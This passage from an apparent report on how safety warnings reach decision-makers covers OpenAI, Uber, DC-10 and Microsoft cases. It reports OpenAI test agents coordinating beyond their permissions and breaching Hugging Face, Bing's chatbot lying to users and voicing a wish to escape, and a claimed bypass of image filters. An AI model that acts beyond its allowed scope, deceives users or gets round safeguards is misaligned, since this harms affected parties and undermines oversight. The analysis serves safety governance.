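| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved | OpenAI told Hugging Face and began shutting down the tests |

More than six weeks passed between the first sighting of a warning sign and the Hugging Face break-in. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, describes the early signs as ones the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

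None of the entries in the table is itself safety dissent. An alert from a monitoring tool is not an objection, and OpenAI does not record anyone arguing on 27 June that the test should stop, although somebody may have. An investigator would want that day's on-call messages, which would show whether the staff who let the test continue overruled a colleague or all agreed.

Some executives knew that employees considered the monitoring inadequate, and some technical staff knew that agents were doing things they weren't supposed to do. Together, these facts would have been much more alarming than either alone. Barry Turner's scheme covers cases like this, in which nobody combines the facts in time. The published accounts date the emails only to "months" before the breach, so it is unclear whether the executives could have made the connection when they replied or only later.

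The losses also seem to differ in kind. In early July, responders fixed what they took to be a compromised piece of software, and the leaders above them didn't understand that the agents' coordination mattered more. That is close to what Diane Vaughan called structural secrecy. OpenAI similarly says that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. The emails can't be explained that way, because they described the hazard to people with the authority to slow the tests. On the newspaper's account, those people chose the schedule, which in the terms used for Challenger means that executives received the warning and overruled it.

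OpenAI's report also lends some support to what the two employees said. The company had long monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had focused on models doing coding work inside the company and less on research tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company based this figure on its own replay of an incident it already understood, so the figure probably overstates how well the new monitoring would have worked.

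Better monitoring alone arguably would not have helped. A tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the people who investigated it let the test continue. OpenAI had no rule then for what to do when nobody was sure, but it has since adopted one. If the staff who receive a severe alert can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Whoever wants to continue now has to show that the alarm is false, which reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before the Challenger launch.

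OpenAI also plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can pause a test or approve its restart. These changes should make a repeat of 27 June less likely. But they deal with what models do, and would not clearly help an employee who wrote, before anything had gone wrong, that the company wasn't watching its tests closely enough. That would require something more like the NRC's or NASA's procedure. OpenAI has also said little in public about the emails. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), twenty members of Congress complained in October that the company's reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the emails.

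### The Uber email

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in the operations team that tested Uber's self-driving cars, emailed the self-driving unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, and other executives and lawyers. Five days later one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Information, a technology news site, published the email's contents that December.

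Miller wrote that the cars were routinely getting into accidents, that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and that some of the operators behind the wheel were poorly vetted or trained. He recommended cutting the fleet by 85% and putting two people in each car. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one the previous autumn.

This warning was better than most because it went straight to people who could act, described the hazard with figures, and asked for specific changes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, found that the probable cause was the operator being distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. A second person in the car might well have noticed that she was not watching the road.

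The episode is still weak evidence that Uber's executives suppressed a warning. They had five days, including a weekend, to consider a proposal to shut down most of a test programme. An executive could have read it, taken it seriously and called a meeting for the following week. When the email became public, Uber said its team was focused on returning to the road safely and would resume testing only after making key safety improvements. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that month, with two people in each car.

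Miller described an earlier, more telling incident in the same email. In November 2017, a test car in Pittsburgh drove onto a pavement. By his account, colleagues did almost nothing about the report for several days, until he came across it and pressed them. There was time to act in that case, but it took a persistent manager to get colleagues to do so.

The OpenAI employees, by contrast, wrote months ahead and got an answer. If their exchange were published, an investigator could learn more from it than from Miller's email, though the email is more famous and more precise.

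### Why retaliation is hard to prove

A dissenter who gets no satisfactory answer has to consider what happens to people who persist. The OpenAI executive who lost her job in January 2026 led the company's work on product policy. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that she had opposed a planned feature to let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. She had told colleagues that the feature might harm users and that the company's safeguards against child-exploitation material and teenage access were not good enough.

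No public finding supports either OpenAI's stated reason, sexual discrimination against a male colleague, or her denial of it.

The order of events proves little here. Someone whose job is to review products for safety will often object to launches, so almost any dismissal from that job will come soon after an objection. Better evidence would include whether the discrimination complaint came before or after she opposed the feature, whether the people who dismissed her had supported the feature, and how the company had treated other managers who faced similar complaints. Nearly all of this is in personnel files, which the company has a legitimate reason to keep private because they also concern the complainant.

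Even the full file might not settle it, because an employer may act on a genuine complaint about conduct it would have overlooked in a more agreeable manager. The same difficulty arose in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers said OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out or working with outsiders, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information.

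Colleagues who are deciding whether to raise a concern can't see the file either, so they may conclude that objecting is dangerous even if the dismissal was proper. The safest course for someone reconstructing the path of a warning is to record the dismissal separately from what happened to the objection, and to write "ended by punishment" only where a document or a tribunal connects the two.

### Signs that a report has stalled

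A report can stall for a long time without anyone refusing it. The sender, or an investigator with access to the correspondence, can see several signs of this well before an accident.

- **Nobody owns it.** In September 2026 Patrick Wardle, of the security non-profit Objective-See Foundation, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations. As 凤凰网 recounts, the report sat in OpenAI's official programme until Wardle contacted friends at the company, and Stuckey, directly. They responded promptly, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. If a report moves only because the sender knows the right people, it had no owner.
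- **There is no written answer.** A manager who says "we're looking at it" has given the sender nothing to appeal against. A real answer names the decision and the reasons for it, as the NRC's rules require.
- **The answer is about the schedule and the question was about risk.** An executive may disagree that the hazard is serious, or may accept that it is and explain why the company should run it anyway. A reply that the tests must finish on time does neither. It leaves the sender unable to tell whether anyone has assessed the danger at all.
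- **Someone closes the item without asking the sender.** The records then show a problem as solved while engineers are still working on it, as happened with the shuttle's seals just before Challenger flew.
- **The decision is due after the event.** A review that will report in the autumn can't protect anyone from a test in July. The sender should ask early whether the activity will pause in the meantime, and treat a refusal to say as a no.

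## From one company to its partner

Sometimes managers accept an engineer's warning but can't act on it because another company controls the design or the product's release date. Someone then has to pass the warning to the partner, and the contract between the two companies affects whether anyone does.

A contract can help dissent reach a partner company by requiring each side to report defects, scheduling technical meetings where they can do so, or giving one company a say in the other's decisions. NASA expected a recommendation from Morton Thiokol before launching Challenger, so Thiokol's engineers at least had a way to raise their objection.

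Other common contract terms work against this. If the contract doesn't say who pays for a redesign, the company that asks for one may have to pay. Confidentiality terms may stop engineers from showing test results to their counterparts or to a regulator. Many contracts route communication through one approved contact on each side, often a commercial manager, who then decides whether to pass on technical objections but may not be able to judge them. And when one company makes a component and another builds it into a product, each can believe that the other is responsible for a defect.

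### The DC-10 cargo door

McDonnell Douglas designed the DC-10, a wide-body airliner that entered service in 1971, and hired Convair, a division of General Dynamics, to build the fuselage and cargo doors. The doors opened outwards, so air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against the latches. If a door came off in flight, the hold lost its air at once while the cabin above stayed pressurised. The pressure difference could break the cabin floor, which the pilots' control lines ran through.

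A DC-10 cargo door blew off during a ground test in 1970. According to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, knew about it, and the agency ordered a correction. On 12 June 1972, an American Airlines DC-10 carrying 67 people lost its rear cargo door at about 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario. The cabin floor partly collapsed, but the pilots landed and everyone survived. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Report. American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* that the door could look closed when its latches had not engaged properly.

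Fifteen days after the accident, Dan Applegate, Convair's director of product engineering, wrote a memo to J.B. Hurt, who managed the company's DC-10 support programme. He began with Convair's potential liability. He wrote that the latching system had become steadily less safe since 1968, and that the 1970 test had shown that sudden loss of pressure in the hold could be catastrophic. He warned that cargo doors were bound to come open within the next twenty years and that he would "expect this to usually result in the loss of the airplane" (quoted in MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*). He wanted changes to the door and above all to the floor, so that an aircraft could survive losing a door.

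Hurt did not dispute the facts. He replied that Convair had accepted McDonnell Douglas's floor design years earlier without objecting, and that if Convair now asked for a redesign, it might have to pay much or all of the cost. Convair's managers met and decided not to press McDonnell Douglas. Hurt later said they thought McDonnell Douglas already knew everything Applegate had written. The memo became public through the lawsuits that followed the Paris crash, and in March 1975 The New York Times reported that Convair had apparently never sent the warning on.

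The contract that stopped Applegate's warning was also part of why he wrote it. He feared that Convair would be liable for a crash, and Design News' *Designed for Disaster* adds that he thought McDonnell Douglas was setting the company up to take the blame. His superiors also worried about liability, but for the cost of the redesign, which was more immediate than a lawsuit over a crash that might never happen. If Convair had spoken up, it would have borne the cost, while most of the benefit would have gone to passengers, airlines and McDonnell Douglas.

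The managers' argument that McDonnell Douglas already knew deserves some weight, since the company had seen both the 1970 test and the Windsor accident. But it had no letter from the doors' builder saying that the planned repairs were not enough. It would have had to answer such a letter, or explain in court why it hadn't.

The warning could also have reached someone able to act without going through Convair. The FAA could have issued an airworthiness directive, which airlines must obey. Instead it reached what Time calls a "gentleman's agreement" to let the manufacturer make its own fix in its own time. MiGFlug, a company that sells jet flights, names the parties as John Shaffer, the FAA's administrator, and Jackson McGowen, the head of McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division. McDonnell Douglas then relied on service bulletins, which recommend changes to airlines but do not legally bind them.

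On 6 July 1972, nine days after Applegate's memo, the board sent Shaffer the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972). The board asked him to require a door that could not appear locked unless its pins were fully engaged, and vents to relieve the pressure on the cabin floor. The regulator therefore had an official warning about both the door and the floor without hearing from Convair. Convair's silence probably mattered less than accounts centred on Applegate imply, though a second warning, from the manufacturer's own subcontractor, would have made the informal agreement harder to defend.

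Under the agreement, McDonnell Douglas was supposed to modify the aircraft still on its assembly line, including one for Turkish Airlines. Three inspectors signed records stating that workers had made the change to that aircraft, but the workers had not. John Brizendine, the head of the company's Douglas division, conceded this in Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* and had no explanation. On 3 March 1974, the aircraft lost its rear cargo door after taking off from Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people aboard.

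Three days later the FAA issued its order. A letter from the NTSB (1974) shows that the order simply made three existing bulletins compulsory. McDonnell Douglas had published them on 30 May, 19 June and 3 July 1972, the first before the Windsor accident. A later version, the FAA's *74-08-04 McDonnell Douglas* (1975), required airlines to fit inspection ports and warning placards before any aircraft flew again. The FAA had been able to compel these door changes for about twenty months.

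Convair withheld Applegate's memo after discussing it at a meeting. The board's recommendations, however, reached an official who had the power to ground the fleet but preferred to rely on the manufacturer's promise.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and the joint safety board

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and licenses its models for products such as the Bing search engine. In principle, the two companies had a better arrangement than Convair and McDonnell Douglas. Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures dated from 2021. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product, and they had applied the process to several models, including GPT-4. A board like this can decide in advance which company is responsible for handling a defect, because both companies examine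 the model before the public uses it.

In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 quietly on Bing users in India, against OpenAI's advice and without the board's clearance. This account comes from Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes an April 2026 investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz for The New Yorker. The investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

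Microsoft has changed its account of the chatbot tests it ran in India. In February 2023, it told the technology news site The Verge that "Sydney", a name the Bing chatbot used for itself, was an old code name for a chat feature built on earlier models. It said it had started testing that feature in India in late 2020. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but the company later acknowledged that some of them had, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

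The first denial may have been an honest mistake. Lokmat Times, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says only a few teams at Microsoft could see the models' code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so a spokesman might well have asked a team that didn't know which model was running. But if people inside Microsoft couldn't tell, OpenAI and the joint board had little chance of finding out on their own.

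The tests also produced warnings from users. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that the chatbot was already misbehaving in public tests in November 2022, three months before its launch. Nobody has established whether those users were talking to GPT-4 or an earlier model. Either way, a joint review of the tests would have given people at both companies a reason to look at the complaints.

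Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, using a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released. In June, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about moving too early. According to The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, OpenAI said that reducing the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers might take time. Soon after the launch, the chatbot insulted users and lied to them (Business Today, 2023). It also told a New York Times columnist that it was in love with him and wanted to escape the search engine (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns.

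On this account, OpenAI warned the right company about the right hazard and Microsoft *received and overruled* the warning, but the evidence is less firm than that summary suggests. The Journal relied on unnamed sources who spoke after the chatbot had embarrassed Microsoft, when OpenAI had an obvious interest in appearing to have been cautious. Nobody has published the warning itself, so it is unclear whether OpenAI asked for a delay or only mentioned that the answers needed work. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to discount the warning, because OpenAI's ChatGPT was competing for the same users.

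The Indian test is the more serious failure of the partnership. Companies can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot is ready, but a joint board can't resolve the disagreement if a product team can give users access to a model without asking the board.

### Shane Jones and the image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, learned that the arrangement could also fail an individual employee. In late 2023 he was testing DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image model, and Copilot Designer, the Microsoft product built on it. He found what he believed was a way around some of the filters meant to prevent harmful images. He reported it to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI himself.

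The table follows the letters collected in Jones (2024), *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, with the companies' replies from press reports.

| Date | Recipient | What Jones wanted | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early December 2023 | Microsoft, then OpenAI | A repair to the filters | OpenAI said it had investigated and that his method did not bypass its safety systems |
| 14 December 2023 | OpenAI's board, in a public letter on LinkedIn | Suspension of DALL·E 3 | Microsoft's legal department had him delete the letter |
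| 30 January 2024 | Senators Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, Representative Adam Smith and Washington's attorney general | An examination of the risks and of Microsoft's conduct | Senate committee staff met him in February |
| 14 February 2024 | Senior leaders at Microsoft, in an internal post | Temporary withdrawal of Copilot Designer | Over 70,000 views; the product stayed available |
| 6 March 2024 | A committee of Microsoft's board | Independent inquiries into the deletion, the marketing and the reporting system | Microsoft said publicly that it had recommended its internal channels |
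| 6 March 2024 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency | Help in warning the public | The agency confirmed receipt and declined further comment |

Copilot Designer was a Microsoft product that used OpenAI's model, and Microsoft first told Jones to report the flaw to OpenAI himself. That made some sense, since the flaw was in the model. But Microsoft could have withdrawn the product, added a warning or raised the age rating on its app without OpenAI's help, and Jones asked for all three. By leaving him to contact OpenAI, Microsoft also gave up the chance to support his report.

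OpenAI told GeekWire, a technology news site, in January 2024 that it had investigated Jones's report immediately and found that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft took the same view. Jones maintained that the flaw was still there on the morning of 14 December. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that the television network CNBC later reproduced his results with Copilot Designer. That supports his broader complaint that the product made violent and sexualised images, but it doesn't settle who was right about the original technique.

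Jones told his managers about the LinkedIn letter soon after posting it. His manager said that the legal department wanted it deleted at once and would email its reasons. Jones writes that the email never came and that the department would not speak to him directly. A company can have a fair reason to stop an employee from publicising a security flaw before it is fixed, but the letter did not explain how to exploit this one. Microsoft could have delivered the letter privately through its observer on OpenAI's board, whose membership had just changed in the crisis of November 2023, but Jones never learned whether it did.

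Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that forwarded to five people, and it gave senders no tracking number or deadline for a reply. A senior leader on Copilot Designer told Jones that the office didn't pass reports about the product to the people running it. If that is accurate, a warning could fail to get from one Microsoft department to another.

The letters to politicians and the FTC reached people who could ask questions but were unlikely to withdraw a product quickly. Jones sensibly adapted his case for the FTC by describing a company that advertised its tool as suitable for everyone while knowing that it produced harmful images. That complaint is closer to the agency's work on misleading marketing than one about a faulty filter would be.

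On 8 March, two days after the letters and its own report, CNBC found that Copilot Designer had begun to refuse several of the prompts Jones had complained about, including "pro choice". Microsoft said it was making adjustments and adding controls. Jones had been raising the problem internally for three months, so the publicity probably explains the timing better than the letters do. The change was much smaller than he had asked for, because blocking particular words leaves the model as it was. An Associated Press report carried by the Durango Herald says Microsoft thanked Jones for his effort in testing its technology. Neither the board committee nor the FTC is known to have published any finding.

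### A question from Anthropic to Palantir

In the cases above, somebody withheld a warning or declined to act on it. In early 2026, a partner may instead have passed on an objection that nobody had made.

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US military partly through Palantir, a defence software company. American forces raided Venezuela on 3 January 2026 and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation (*Axios' Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud (2026)*). Someone at Anthropic then reportedly raised the subject with someone at Palantir, and the parties describe that conversation differently.

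**The Pentagon's version.** A senior defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether the raid had used Anthropic's tools. The Palantir executive relayed the question to the department and said it implied that Anthropic might disapprove. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) places the exchange in one of the companies' regular check-ins. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, said on a podcast that he had feared the software might refuse a task in the next operation and put people at risk. He told Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, about this fear, according to Fortune (2026).

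Anthropic told Axios that it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the department, or with Palantir outside routine technical conversations. It called the account given to Albergotti false. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that when Hegseth raised the matter in person on 24 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had expressed any such concern.

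Reporters could not reach Palantir for comment, according to WFMD, an American radio station. Its executive's impression is therefore known only through unnamed officials, who were in a dispute with Anthropic at the time.

The many press accounts provide little corroboration, because most of them trace back to officials on one side. They also differ on details. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* cites a Wall Street Journal report that an employee, not an executive, asked how, rather than whether, the military had used the model.

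In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California later examined what appears to be the same exchange, though the relevant passages name neither Palantir nor the raid. Michael swore that an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a comment to a military software vendor, had questioned the use of the technology. The judge noted that the government's evidence didn't establish whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the job, about morality or legality, or about something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Both sides accepted that Amodei had told the department, before it penalised the company, that Anthropic had no objection.

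So it is doubtful that this was safety dissent, since Anthropic had good reason to ask the question even if it had no objection. It relied solely on its contract to bar the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The company could not see the military's prompts or control the model once the military had installed it, so it had to ask the customer or the partner in between to learn how anyone was using Claude. The written record can't rule out that the executive did disapprove and phrased the question accordingly, and only the two people who spoke could say.

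By the Pentagon's own account, though, the Palantir executive passed on both the question and an interpretation of it. In most earlier cases in this subject a gatekeeper softened a warning, but here one seems to have strengthened it, making the supplier look like a threat. In his memo of 2 March, Michael listed the questioning among his reasons for calling Anthropic a national security risk.

Michael's worry about a refusal had some basis. In the ruling described in Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, an appeals court observed that Claude had more than once declined tasks that government users requested. But customers can test beforehand for refusals that come from how a company trained a model, and those refusals do not depend on whether an executive asks a question afterwards.

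On 27 August the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, and wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law, finding that the department had acted because of the contract terms and not Anthropic's views on regulation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, a supplier can't be sure that the law will protect it if it asks how a partner is using its system.

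### What to check in a partnership

Anyone assessing a partnership should find out whether it has a joint safety body that can stop a release, and whether a release needs that body's approval or goes ahead unless the body objects. Under the second rule, a team can avoid an objection by not telling the body about the release. The agreement should count small trials on real users as releases, or the Indian test could happen again. Each company should also give the body a full list of the models it has put in front of users, so that someone can check it against the list of approvals.

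Each company needs a named safety contact who has technical knowledge, a deputy, and the authority to pause work or get an answer from someone who can pause it. The contact should not also manage the commercial relationship. If OpenAI and Microsoft had each had such a contact, the two would have had to agree on which company would deal with Jones's report. Anthropic's question would have been less open to interpretation if Anthropic had sent it in writing to a safety contact at Palantir and explained why it was asking.

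The contract should also require each company to forward safety concerns within a fixed number of days, in the author's own words, and to tell the author when it has done so. Under this rule, Hurt could have attached his disagreement to Applegate's memo, but Convair would still have had to forward it. The duty won't work if forwarding a concern makes a company liable for the repair. The contract therefore has to set out separately how the companies divide costs, and state that passing on a concern neither admits fault nor breaches confidentiality. It should say the same about reports to a regulator.

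Written terms are limited evidence, since OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board when the Indian test took place. An assessor can learn more by asking both companies what safety concern last passed between them, when each recorded it, and who answered. If their records differ, the next concern may well get lost at the same point.

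## From staff and executives to the board

A company's board can overrule its executives, so it is a natural place to take a concern they have rejected. But directors see little of the company's work firsthand. Most boards meet only a few times a year, and the chief executive usually has a seat, helps set the agenda and supervises the people who write the board's papers. Directors therefore rely mostly on the people they oversee to tell them whether a product is safe.

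A board depends less on the chief executive for safety information if it has a committee that receives safety reports on a fixed schedule, or if staff can reach directors without going through a manager. US law requires a direct route only for complaints about accounting and auditing. The audit committee of a listed company must have a procedure for employees to make these complaints anonymously, but an employee who thinks the product is dangerous may have no direct route to the board.

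### The duty to stay informed

Boeing, Anthropic and many other large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs what their directors owe them. In 1963 the state's supreme court ruled that directors did not have to look for wrongdoing until something made them suspicious. A lower-court judge, William Allen, took a stricter view in the 1996 Caremark case. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. Allen approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing them the information they need.

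The supreme court turned this into a test in 2006. Directors breach their duty if they do not try to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. They do not breach it merely by having a system that works badly.

For years almost nobody won under this test. Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) involved Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board's minutes showed no sign that anyone had passed them on. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time for discussing the subject. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and hired auditors. The supreme court let the case proceed because this showed only that managers had a system for monitoring food safety, and the board needed one too.

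In 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, applied the same reasoning to Boeing's directors after the two 737 MAX crashes. No board committee was responsible for airplane safety, the board set aside no regular time to discuss it, and managers reported on it only when they chose to. According to the shareholders, the board accepted management's assurances after the first crash and treated the accident largely as a public relations problem.

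Both rulings came before trial. The judges assumed the shareholders' allegations were true and asked whether they would amount to a breach, so neither court found that the directors had failed. The Boeing case settled later in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with safety experience and an ombudsperson for employees who do delegated certification work.

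The duty is not very demanding. A board could meet it with a committee, a quarterly report and minutes of the discussion, even if the report was wrong. NASA's four-tier launch review would probably have met it. Still, a regular report makes it somebody's job to tell the directors, and an investigator can see if that person left something out.

Allen himself called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win with. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf and must first show that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. They also need evidence of bad faith before they can question anyone, so they rely on a right to inspect company records. Delaware narrowed that right in 2025, mostly to formal papers such as minutes and board presentations. Those are enough to show that a board never discussed safety, but emails showing that a manager decided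 not to tell the board are now harder to get.

The law is also hard to apply to AI. Judges are more willing to fault directors for ignoring legal requirements than for taking a commercial risk, and regulators supervise both ice cream and airliners closely. If a researcher fears something that no statute forbids, shareholders have a weaker case. In 2023, however, a Delaware judge ruled in a case about McDonald's that executives share the oversight duty and must report serious warning signs upwards. An executive who knowingly fails to pass on an engineer's objection may therefore be breaching a duty to the company, though proving it would be just as hard.

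### What OpenAI's directors knew in November 2023

The board that dismissed Sam Altman governed a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, so nobody could have brought an ordinary shareholder case against it. Enforcement would have fallen to state attorneys general. The directors had almost unlimited formal power over the company's chief executive but, by their own account, lacked reliable information.

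On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to fire him, gave examples in a podcast interview the following May. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman said he strongly disagreed with her recollection. Toner later testified on video in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She attributed the firing to a pattern of behaviour concerning "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", rather than to a single cause, according to Fortune (2026).

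Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned of Microsoft's uncleared test of GPT-4 in India when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway. The director was leaving a six-hour board meeting at which neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned the test. If the report is right, the directors learned only by chance that the company's main safety procedure had failed.

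The largest body of evidence came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, who described it in a deposition in October 2025. When the independent directors asked him for screenshots to support what he was telling them, he sent them a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear, and he used a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

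Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) covers Sutskever's testimony at the May 2026 trial. The headline makes the evidence-gathering sound longer than his deposition does. In the deposition, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had compiled the memo because the directors asked for it.

Most of the memo was about Altman's honesty and management rather than safety dissent. But one part accused him of misleading Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go before the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through that review or whether Altman had supported it. He had once thought he knew, based only on what Murati had told him.

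Sutskever's memo was weakened throughout by its reliance on second-hand evidence. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described. Asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He had suggested people for the directors to interview but didn't know whether they had followed up. The directors had the power to act on the memo and did, but they were relying on one executive's account of what another had told him. Sutskever himself concluded that second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation.

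The directors then proved less powerful than they had seemed. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had not expected staff to feel strongly either way, signed it too. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that four days after the firing, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The threat of exit made the board give in to a manager, whereas Albert Hirschman thought a credible threat of exit would make managers listen.

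Secrecy probably contributed to that. It kept Altman from interfering while the directors deliberated, but it also meant that employees had seen none of the evidence when they had to choose a side. The board went straight from private conversations to dismissal, when it could have first commissioned an outside inquiry or demanded written reports on every safety review. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

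OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to the company's summary of March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal and the directors had not given him a chance to respond. OpenAI has published only the summary.

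Directors can distrust a chief executive's reports about safety without believing that any particular product is dangerous. Toner made this kind of complaint, which is compatible with WilmerHale's conclusion. The review therefore doesn't prove that the crisis had nothing to do with safety, though people often cite it as proof. The summary doesn't cover whether Altman gave the board wrong information about safety reviews, the most important question for anyone studying how warnings reach directors. The underlying interviews might settle it.

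### A memo that went straight to the board

A few months later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a much more junior employee, lost his job after writing to the directors. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz's commentary on events at the company, summarises the account Aschenbrenner gave in a June 2024 podcast interview.

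Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI was not protecting its model weights and technical secrets well enough against spies, especially Chinese ones. After a major security incident, he shared it with the board. Human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. When OpenAI later fired him, he said, someone told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

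OpenAI's stated reason for firing Aschenbrenner was that he had leaked information. He said this referred to a planning document he had shared with outside researchers after removing anything confidential. The company objected to a line about preparing for human-level AI in 2027 or 2028, a goal he said was already public.

That July, an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they did not lead to his departure. She said OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security, including the incident, which she said it had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined.

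The two sides may be talking about different incidents, because Aschenbrenner described one that happened after he had written his memo. The spokeswoman denied that his concerns led to the firing, but she did not deny that human resources had warned him for going to the board. Companies normally document formal warnings, so this one should be easy to check if either side releases the document. The reason for the firing is harder to establish, as in other disputed dismissals.

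Aschenbrenner said that the memo reached the board and that directors then pressed management about security. Any retaliation would have come too late to stop this warning and would mainly deter other employees from writing to a director. Even a board with every committee a lawyer would recommend can hear nothing from staff if they expect a reprimand for contacting it.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

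OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, less than ten days after dissolving the Superalignment team (Fortune, 2024). Altman was an original member but left that September, when the company made the committee an independent committee of the board. OpenAI named four members then: Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, the only independent director from 2023 to keep his seat; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

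The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. He keeps his government job but recuses himself there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. His appointment matters for dissent because he could judge a researcher's technical objection without asking management to explain it.

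Stokel-Walker reports that under an October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, the committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Normally, though, an internal group of staff assesses each model, and the chief executive or his delegate decides whether it is safe enough. To intervene, the committee therefore has to overrule a decision already made, and company leaders brief it on the safety tests.

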